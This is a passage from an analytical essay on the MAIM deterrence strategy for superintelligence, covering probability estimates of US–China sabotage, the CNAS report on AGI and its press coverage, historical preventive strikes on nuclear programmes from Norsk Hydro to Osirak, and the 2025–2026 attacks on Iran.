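In both examples, the state being deterred knows that it is doing something hostile, whether hacking into a power grid or flying into foreign airspace. But an AI company that hands a little more of its research to its own models may see this as ordinary engineering, and its government may not know about it. Vague threats probably work less well on people who do not realise that they are close to provoking a response.

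David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, raised another problem with the recursion red line. Recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, and that states could otherwise agree on an earlier line with a wider safety margin. But a state enforcing an earlier line would be attacking something less clearly dangerous, on weaker evidence.

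One weak point in the argument is that states may lack good evidence of a rival's progress. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state with poor intelligence might attack too soon, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worried that states would be unable to observe each other's progress and that a sudden jump in capability would catch them off guard. CNAS also allows that AGI might emerge at no distinct, observable moment.

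Hendrycks and Khoja agree that all this makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. This is a fair defence of their prediction but a weaker one of their advice, because a government that has come to see sabotage as normal, and has plans ready for it, will find it easier to act on bad evidence. Inspections would help if rivals allowed them, but the states that most needed to hide their progress would be the least willing to allow them.

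Fear of retaliation is probably the best reason to expect restraint. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. American AI infrastructure is also so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that Washington might see an attack on it as the start of a larger conflict. Delaney replies that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. He also notes that attacks on American soil would seem less far-fetched if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, though, fear of superintelligence would not have started the war.

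China may also be able to copy the leader instead of attacking it, if it can steal American model weights until late in the race. Its shortage of chips limits this option, because a country with less compute gets less out of the same model.

Delaney's 60% covers the whole escalation ladder, so it should not be read as an estimate of how likely China is to bomb anything. The figure seems reasonable for cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology and would readily add data centres to their targets. But Delaney's argument does not suggest a probability anywhere near 60% for missile strikes on American soil.

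### Would the United States back down?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in must stop its AI programme, and a state that refuses may lose the programme to sabotage. The two outcomes have "essentially the same costs", so the state might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

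Invented numbers can illustrate this objection and the best answer to it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1 to the United States, its ordinary AI business is worth 0.3, and racing costs 0.1. Chinese sabotage has an 80% chance of succeeding, which would destroy both the superintelligence project and the ordinary business. Racing is worth 0.2 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 0.16. If China demands that the United States halt all advanced AI, giving in is worth nothing, so the United States races.

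Suppose instead that China demands only that the United States refrain from recursion. If the United States gives in, it keeps its ordinary business, worth 0.3, which is a better outcome than racing. The narrower demand makes the threat effective because it leaves the United States with something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend threats of this kind, tied to the riskiest methods so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. They add that a rival that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

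The sabotage also has to work, and it might not delay the United States for long. The Americans could move training into hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney mentions that China could, with fewer resources, plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then not trust its own model with military work.

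On American willingness to fight, Delaney argues that the public cares little about dominance over China but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. If the United States slowed its AI programme, China would probably agree to slow its own, because a government frightened enough to attack would also be frightened of superintelligence in general. American leaders could present the slowdown as a safety decision rather than admit they had given in.

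But giving in to sabotage can look weak, and hawks could win the argument in Washington. American officials might also think China was bluffing, because many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. If China then escalated to prove it was serious, both governments would be under more pressure at home than before.

The premises affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard, and the United States is less likely to race openly if it expects that China would attack and that the United States would then back down.

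### What the 25% covers

Delaney multiplies 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 to get 0.252, or about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. He says he takes the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication doesn't require this, because each later figure assumes the earlier premises hold. The second assumes that China expects ruin, and the third also assumes that China has attacked.

If the three figures were separate estimates, it would matter whether the premises were independent. All three could be true together as often as 60% of the time if they tended to be true in the same circumstances, or almost never if they did not. Anyone who borrows Delaney's method should therefore estimate how likely China is to attack if it already expects ruin, which may be quite different from how likely it is to attack in general.

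The result is also sensitive. Raising each figure by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each gives 15%.

Two other numbers follow from his estimates, although he does not report them. The chance that China expects ruin and attacks effectively enough to cause a six-month delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The 17% is more relevant to the risk of general war than the 25%, because any war that began with MAIM would most likely begin after the United States refused to back down. It is not a forecast of war, since the attacks might all be cyberattacks and the United States might repair the damage and carry on.

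The 25% figure leaves out cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States never to race. China would then not need to attack, so the premise that it attacks would be false. Delaney's conclusion allows for deterrence by "threats and/or actions", but his second premise covers only actions. His figure may therefore understate how often deterrence would work.

### If cyberattacks stop working

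MAIM is least dangerous when cyberattacks work well, because if China can disable an American project through its computers, it has less reason to use missiles. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to seek "cybersecurity level 5", a standard of protection meant to hold off the most capable state hackers.

If American companies secured their systems well enough, perhaps with the help of AI that found and fixed their vulnerabilities, China would lose the ability to sabotage them with cyberattacks, the options least likely to start a war. It could still try covert physical sabotage and assassination, but threatening missile strikes might be the only way to stop a large, well-guarded programme. The United States would have more to fear from such a threat, but also more reason to doubt that China would carry it out, because a strike would invite retaliation against Chinese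 territory. The same security measures would keep out spies, so Chinese leaders would know less about the American programme just as their remaining options became more drastic.

A network left open to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals and smaller states, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping powerful AI away from rogue actors. Stronger security is therefore hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortifies its project while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, other states will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. But a company that feared only thieves would build many of the same defences.

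Whether MAIM is desirable depends on the alternative. Delaney describes three outcomes: a war over AI that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown shared by both countries, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept a considerable risk of war to gain time, but someone who thinks engineers will solve the problem of control anyway should find the same risk appalling. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

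### What CNAS recommended, and what the press said it recommended

MAIM's critics usually imagine China attacking the United States. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security official, instead considered how the United States might stop China.

The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and would sometimes fail. This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on at least one government expecting AGI to bring dominance.

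Stokes discusses interventions ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical strikes. In the passage quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, his reason is that states already treat them to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He lists kinetic attacks as the "final option" and says they would be the most dangerous and carry the greatest risk of escalation. He thinks bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

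None of the report's nine recommendations calls for bombing. The closest is the scenario exercise on intervening to block a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The others include better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, diplomatic channels with China and allies, and programmes to soften AGI's effects on society.

TechRadar's headline presented the last option on Stokes's list as his proposal. TechRadar also reported that AGI is inevitable according to CNAS's report, but CNAS only assumes for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive. Much of the coverage was second-hand. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, for example, relied on the South China Morning Post and Futurism, a technology site.

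The press had some grounds for alarm, however. The Chinese-language site 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reported that Stokes's options included strikes before China had developed AGI, which would be preventive in the strict sense. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) added that he admitted such measures could lead to all-out war. CNAS was therefore asking the government to prepare for a decision about using force, though not to use it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres merely because China might one day use them for AGI.

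Chinese commentators reacted angrily. Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It emphasised CNAS's links to past American administrations and suggested that such ideas could later become official policy. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. 华侨网 was also critical but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not an American government decision.

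Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, went furthest, arguing that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to 蕃新聞. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack obvious.

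Hu is not a Chinese official, and he risks nothing by threatening war in an online article. Still, his answer is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires from the threatened side. Asked to imagine an attack on Chinese AI, he wanted to commit China to severe retaliation and did not suggest slowing down or negotiating. Delaney recommends the same commitment to Americans who would rather race than submit to MAIM. If both governments took this advice, each would have promised to escalate at the point where MAIM works only if one of them stops.

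Attacking the targets he lists would also spread the conflict. Many of the American bases in the Asia-Pacific are in Japan and South Korea, so a Chinese missile strike on one of those would hit the territory of an American ally.

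## The record of attacks on nuclear programmes before 2025

Since the 1940s, several governments have bombed or sabotaged a rival's nuclear programme for fear that it would produce a bomb, and others have planned such attacks and then held back. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. None started a war between great powers. But most of the attackers were already at war with their targets, and governments usually decided against striking large or well-protected states.

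### Attacks that went ahead

During the Second World War, German nuclear scientists needed heavy water, a rare form of water used in some reactors. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach the plant in 1942 and failed. Norwegian resistance fighters sabotaged it in early 1943 with Allied support, and that November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship heavy water and equipment home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Stopping the supply from one plant therefore took more than a year and at least four operations, even with local help. Because the two sides were already at war, the attackers did not have to consider whether these operations would start one.

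Osirak was a harder decision because Israel and Iraq were not fighting each other at the time. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear sites, inspected it. In 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites to Iran, which was not interested. Iran became interested after Saddam Hussein invaded it in September 1980. Within days, Iranian jets attacked the reactor on their way home from another raid, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

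The allies on both sides stayed out. The United States, Israel's main backer, joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the raid and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that France had lost a citizen and a reactor, but responded by refusing further help to Iraq's nuclear programme. Libya tried to widen the conflict by asking Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, but neither showed much interest.

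In 2007 Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean assistance. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the US air force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the site alone that September. Few leaders condemned the raid, and North Korea took no visible action to defend Syria. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

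Israel did not publicly admit to the raid for more than ten years, which probably made it easier for Syria to let the matter drop. Even an attack that satellites can see may therefore leave the victim a way to avoid war if both governments keep quiet. Governments would find it much harder to keep quiet about a strike that set fire to a data centre in Texas.

The attack that most resembles what MAIM's supporters have in mind is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the type needed for a reactor or a bomb. The worm made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel built it together, though neither government has officially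 said so. Outside analysts estimated that it broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months.

Stuxnet supports the view that a state can sabotage a rival's most prized programme without starting a war, but it delayed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly and infected unrelated computers in many other countries. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts regard those attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet. Iran therefore probably did respond, but with cyberattacks rather than missiles.

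Other attackers have hit nuclear sites during larger wars. Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr, an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station, between 1984 and 1988 in a campaign against Iran's economy. West German companies had been helping to build it, and one raid killed a West German nuclear official. Like France in 1981, West Germany did not enter the conflict. AI data centres also employ foreigners and contain foreign companies' equipment. These two cases suggest that a few foreign deaths at such a site would not by themselves bring another state into a conflict.

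### Strikes that governments considered and rejected

In the early 1960s, American officials believed that China would soon test a nuclear weapon. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected the test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". According to William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, Kennedy would think aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's nuclear facilities, since China had only a couple of them. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials also began contingency planning for air attacks.

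Some of the fear concerned America's allies. According to a 1961 State Department report, a Chinese bomb would cause more political and psychological problems than military ones. Asian governments might overestimate China's strength, try to stay on good terms with Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. This resembled the fear Fearon attributes to declining states.

Kennedy wanted help from the Soviet Union, which was formally China's ally under a 1950 treaty but had fallen out with it. Foster said that Kennedy was even willing to give up a proposed NATO-controlled fleet of nuclear missiles to get Moscow's cooperation. Kennedy raised the matter with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, without success. When his envoy Averell Harriman tried again in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev would not even admit to being worried about China's programme, according to the National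 Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

The Americans then discussed the problem with Chiang Ching-kuo, a senior Taiwanese official and the son of Taiwan's leader. Afterwards, the CIA and the Pentagon became more interested in covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos. Such a raid would have been easier to deny than American bombing. But Taiwan's government still hoped to retake the mainland, so relying on it could have pulled the United States into a much larger war.

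Inside the government, the main argument against a strike came from Robert Johnson, a State Department official. In a study in late 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He expected China to continue to limit itself to small border wars and support for revolutionaries, and advised that "present policies require no change". He also warned that the United States would suffer serious political damage if it attacked without the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) probably overstates the study's influence in its title.

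Johnson's analysis did not convince everyone. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike in 1964, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons. But Lyndon Johnson, by then president and facing an election, wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the Soviets were still not interested. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

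The test surprised American analysts because the bomb used enriched uranium. They had assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. An attack planned around plutonium production could therefore have left China's uranium route to a bomb intact. The analysts made this mistake despite a huge intelligence effort, with spy planes and satellites, against a programme that had only a few important sites.

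Five years later, the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China, which by then had a few nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island, and about 50 Soviet soldiers died. More clashes followed. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear weapons facilities.

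The American documents collected in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) show how hard this episode was to interpret. The State Department called Davydov's question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr thinks Davydov may have been testing reactions to a real plan, trying to frighten the Chinese, or both.

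Some American officials saw advantages in a Soviet attack on China. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. But the State Department's academic consultants feared that even a non-nuclear strike would destabilise Asia and Europe, and they urged Washington to avoid any appearance of collusion with Moscow. NATO's political advisers in Brussels prepared to discuss the crisis. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told a Pakistani air marshal that China would answer an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries", and the air marshal told Kissinger.

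The Soviet Union did not strike, for reasons that remain uncertain. Its leaders may never have intended to. The State Department's Soviet specialists had doubted they would, because bombing could not permanently remove the Chinese threat. American nuclear forces also went on alert that October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* gives two explanations from an official American history. President Nixon may have wanted to scare Moscow into pressing North Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet attack on China. If the second explanation is right, the United States used its nuclear forces to protect a government it did not recognise and had considered bombing five years earlier.

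The threats also harmed the Soviet Union's position by giving Chinese leaders a strong reason to improve relations with Washington, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. A government that threatens a rival's AI programme could similarly drive the rival, or nervous neutral countries, towards its enemies, even if it never attacks.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities after IAEA inspectors found irregularities and North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

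South Korea had seriously considered raiding the North's nuclear complex at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and Fuhrmann thinks any American operation would probably have needed South Korean cooperation. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and Kim Young-sam, the South Korean president, later said he had argued strongly against an attack. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China, signed in 1961. American officials judged that the military toll of an attack would be too high and instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and receive two reactors less suited to making weapons. The agreement eventually collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

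South Korea would have suffered much of the retaliation for an American strike on North Korea, which gave it a reason to restrain the United States. Japan and South Korea would be in a similar position if China answered an attack on its data centres by hitting American bases in Asia, as Hu Xijin proposed. They would have good reason to object, and could do so beforehand if Washington consulted them.

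Governments considering these attacks have often asked for help and usually failed to get it. The United States asked the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union sought American help in attacking a South African plant to prevent a bomb test, but did not get it. Israel attacked without Iran in 1981 and without the United States in 2007. An ally's reluctance therefore seems to matter most when the attacker needs the ally's territory or political support, or when the ally would be the first to suffer.

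### Whether bombing Osirak worked

People who favour preventive strikes often cite Osirak as a success. Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general who flew in the raid, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called that claim deeply misleading at best, because it leaves out what Iraq did in the years after 1981.

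The case for the raid is still reasonable. Iraq lost its most important nuclear facility and its French supplier, and it had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 history based on several new Iraqi sources. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, her Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons there.

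Participants and later writers describe a similar change. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in 2006 that "we were only dabbling" before the attack and that the government poured in resources afterwards. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. It uses the case to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a state's militarily successful attack makes it less safe in the long run.

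These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a raid can make a bomb harder to build and also make a government try harder to build it. The main dispute is over what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can know. He might have started a weapons programme a few years later anyway, with better-trained scientists. Khadduri was speaking 25 years after the event, and he had an obvious reason to present the earlier work as harmless.

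Even so, Braut-Hegghammer's account seems closer to the truth. Iraq's programme stopped in 1991 because Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to a war, not because of anything Israel destroyed in 1981. The raid also made the programme harder to monitor. American aircraft did not attack some Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

The simple model of a limited strike leaves out any increase in the rival's effort after the attack. This omission could matter a great deal for AI. If a foreign power bombed a company's data centres, the company's government might take over the work, pay for far more of it and keep it secret.

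Braut-Hegghammer suggests, as a plausible but unproven hypothesis, that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may give up, since rebuilding would be expensive and suppliers might refuse to help. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the hypothesis fairly well, since it needed foreign help to build its reactor and never replaced it. American and Chinese AI companies would be more like the advanced programmes.

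### What the statistical studies found

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other state before, when that state was highly authoritarian, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

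Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier fighting, with a standard error of 1.006. The coefficient measures how strongly earlier fighting is associated with attacks or plans to attack, and its 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Earlier fighting therefore almost certainly matters, but its effect could be modest or enormous. Another team reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code, which rules out an arithmetic mistake but does not show that Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

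Classification complicates any list of such cases. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the discussions of attacking China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson later found evidence that Bundy himself had passed on Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and sought Soviet cooperation. A list compiled in 1988 might well have left the case out.

In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attacks. Yet Fuhrmann's survey includes several cases in which such fears did hold governments back. In the 1980s, India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but the government called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Fuhrmann thinks that war with Pakistan would have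 been possible, perhaps likely, if India had gone ahead.

The conflict probably arises because the study counts serious plans as well as attacks, and a government can draw up a plan without facing the consequences of carrying it out. Fear of retaliation may deter a president from ordering a strike much more than it deters officials from considering one. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it offers no evidence that China or the United States would ignore the other's nuclear forces.

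The pattern suggests that the United States is more likely than China to consider attacking. China is authoritarian and fought the United States in Korea, so an American government considering a strike on Chinese AI would fit the pattern well. A Chinese attack on the United States would fit less well, because every attack Fuhrmann lists on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view that the leading state may be the more likely attacker, though the two arguments have little else in common.

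In a second study, published in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had worked. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Attacks during wars were less successful, often because they missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The strikes that caused delays came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when strikes are hardest to justify under international law.

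### Why the record is hard to use

The finding about peacetime rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps count two peacetime strikes, Osirak and al-Kibar, both carried out by Israel. Braut-Hegghammer adds Norway, for a total of three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear infrastructure. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, lists nine, including the entire 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few cases, changing a definition can change the sample a lot.

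The success rate in Malin's list depends on how success is defined. He records that attackers destroyed their targets in six of the nine cases, but he also includes Osirak and the raids on Bushehr among the attacks that missed key targets because of poor intelligence. An attack can destroy its assigned target while the rest of the programme survives.

The cases are not a random sample either, which introduces selection bias. Suppose there are twenty nuclear programmes. Ten depend on a single building, and a strike would delay each of them by five years. The other ten are spread across many sites, and a strike would delay each by only six months. If governments bomb only the first ten, the average delay in the historical record will be five years. Anyone who applied that figure to a dispersed programme would overestimate the delay by a factor of ten.

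Selection bias can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Governments tend to attack the rivals they fear most, and these may also be the most determined to rebuild. The threat of attack may also have discouraged some states from starting a programme, as Debs and Monteiro's model predicts, and a list of attacks would omit these successes.

Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recommends studying close calls as well as actual events when the events are rare, and applies this method to the risk of nuclear war. The method is useful here too, because the rejected strikes on China and North Korea reveal more about attacking a strong state than the bombing of al-Kibar does. But governments keep their close calls secret. The American government did not release Foster's account of Kennedy's remarks for thirty years. Many Soviet and Chinese records are still closed, so the known close calls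 are disproportionately American.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that Israel and the United States were less likely to attack Iran than press coverage implied, partly because neither had fought an open war with it. Both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024, so the link between earlier conflict and attacks on nuclear programmes may still hold. But in 2012 nobody could have used that link to predict the 2024 conflict.

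### From reactors to data centres

The successful attacks had few targets. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site, and Germany had one source of heavy water, a plant in Norway. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran would be harder because its programme was spread out and it had the experts to rebuild. AI capacity would be harder still to destroy, because the United States alone has many large data centres and a company that loses one can rent capacity in another. The closest equivalents to the Norwegian plant would be Taiwan's chip factories or ASML's factory in the Netherlands, but these supply most of the world, probably including the attacker.

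Commercial use distinguishes AI from nuclear technology only in degree, since nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses. A civilian label did not protect Osirak or Bushehr. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under inspection, and the IAEA's director general said that the attack on it was also an attack on the agency's safeguards. Iraq bombed Bushehr although Iran was building it to generate electricity. But few people outside Iraq depended on Osirak, whereas hospitals, banks and foreign governments may all use the data centre where a company trains its models.

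Malin notes that limited force does little to reduce what a country's scientists know. Iraq's scientists went back to work after the 1981 strike, but they still needed years to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. An AI company with a saved copy of its model would have less work to repeat after an attack.

The greatest difference is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons made war less likely, wrote that preventive strikes against nuclear-armed states "are hard to imagine". Fuhrmann replies that governments have considered such strikes. Some prominent Americans called for one on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered one on China in 1969. His only example of an actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities is from the 1991 Gulf War, when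 Iraq, already under heavy bombardment, fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Israel did not retaliate.

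## What the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 achieved and how far the fighting spread

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again, on a far larger scale, on 28 February 2026. Both governments said they wanted to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, so the two campaigns are the most recent test of using force to stop nuclear proliferation. The first campaign lasted twelve days, and the second grew into a regional war that had not ended by early December 2026.

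### Twelve days in June 2025

In April and May 2025 American and Iranian diplomats held five rounds of talks about limits on Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round, and hit nuclear facilities, missile factories, senior officers and nuclear scientists. Iran fired waves of ballistic missiles back at Israel.

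Israel called the attack "pre-emptive", saying Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to the parliamentary briefing in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Strictly speaking, the attack was preventive. American intelligence agencies believed through 2025 that Iran's leaders had not restarted the weapons programme they halted in 2003.

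The United States said at first that it was not involved. On 22 June it bombed Natanz and Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium, and Isfahan, where Iran had dug a network of tunnels. American officials called the operation "very narrowly tailored" and said it was not about regime change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, with no reported casualties. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

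For the United States, the 2025 strikes went much as a supporter of limited strikes would have hoped. It announced a narrow aim and bombed three sites. Iran retaliated against it once, firing missiles at Qatari territory, and apparently hurt nobody. Qatar had taken no part in the bombing, and it stayed out of the war even after the missile attack.

### A much wider war in 2026

Protests over the economy broke out in Iran in December 2025, and the government killed thousands of people while suppressing them. President Trump spoke of rescuing the protesters and moved forces to the region. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks about Iran's nuclear programme in February. The Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, reported significant progress, but Trump said he was "not thrilled", according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Iran would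 not agree to end all uranium enrichment.

On 28 February the United States began Operation Epic Fury, and Israel began a parallel operation called Roaring Lion. Trump gave four aims: to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, to destroy its missiles and missile industry, to destroy its navy, and to end its support for armed groups abroad. He also urged Iranians to "take over your government". Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, along with dozens of other senior figures. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasted this campaign with the limited American strikes on key nuclear targets in June 2025.

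Only the first of Trump's four aims is strictly counterproliferation, although missiles are a borderline case because they could carry a nuclear warhead. American forces had hit more than 10,000 targets by 25 March, yet the nuclear sites seem to have taken little damage. On 4 March the IAEA, using satellite images, reported no damage to facilities containing nuclear material and some damage at the entrances to Natanz. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) still called the effect on nuclear facilities unclear. In November Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that nuclear facilities were hit during the war, but did not describe the damage.

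The 2026 war is therefore poor evidence of what bombing does to a nuclear programme, but better evidence of how a government retaliates when its attackers have killed its leader and called for its overthrow. Iran answered the American strikes of 2025 by attacking one base. In the first two and a half weeks of the 2026 war, it fired more than 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries, according to the British foreign secretary's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026).

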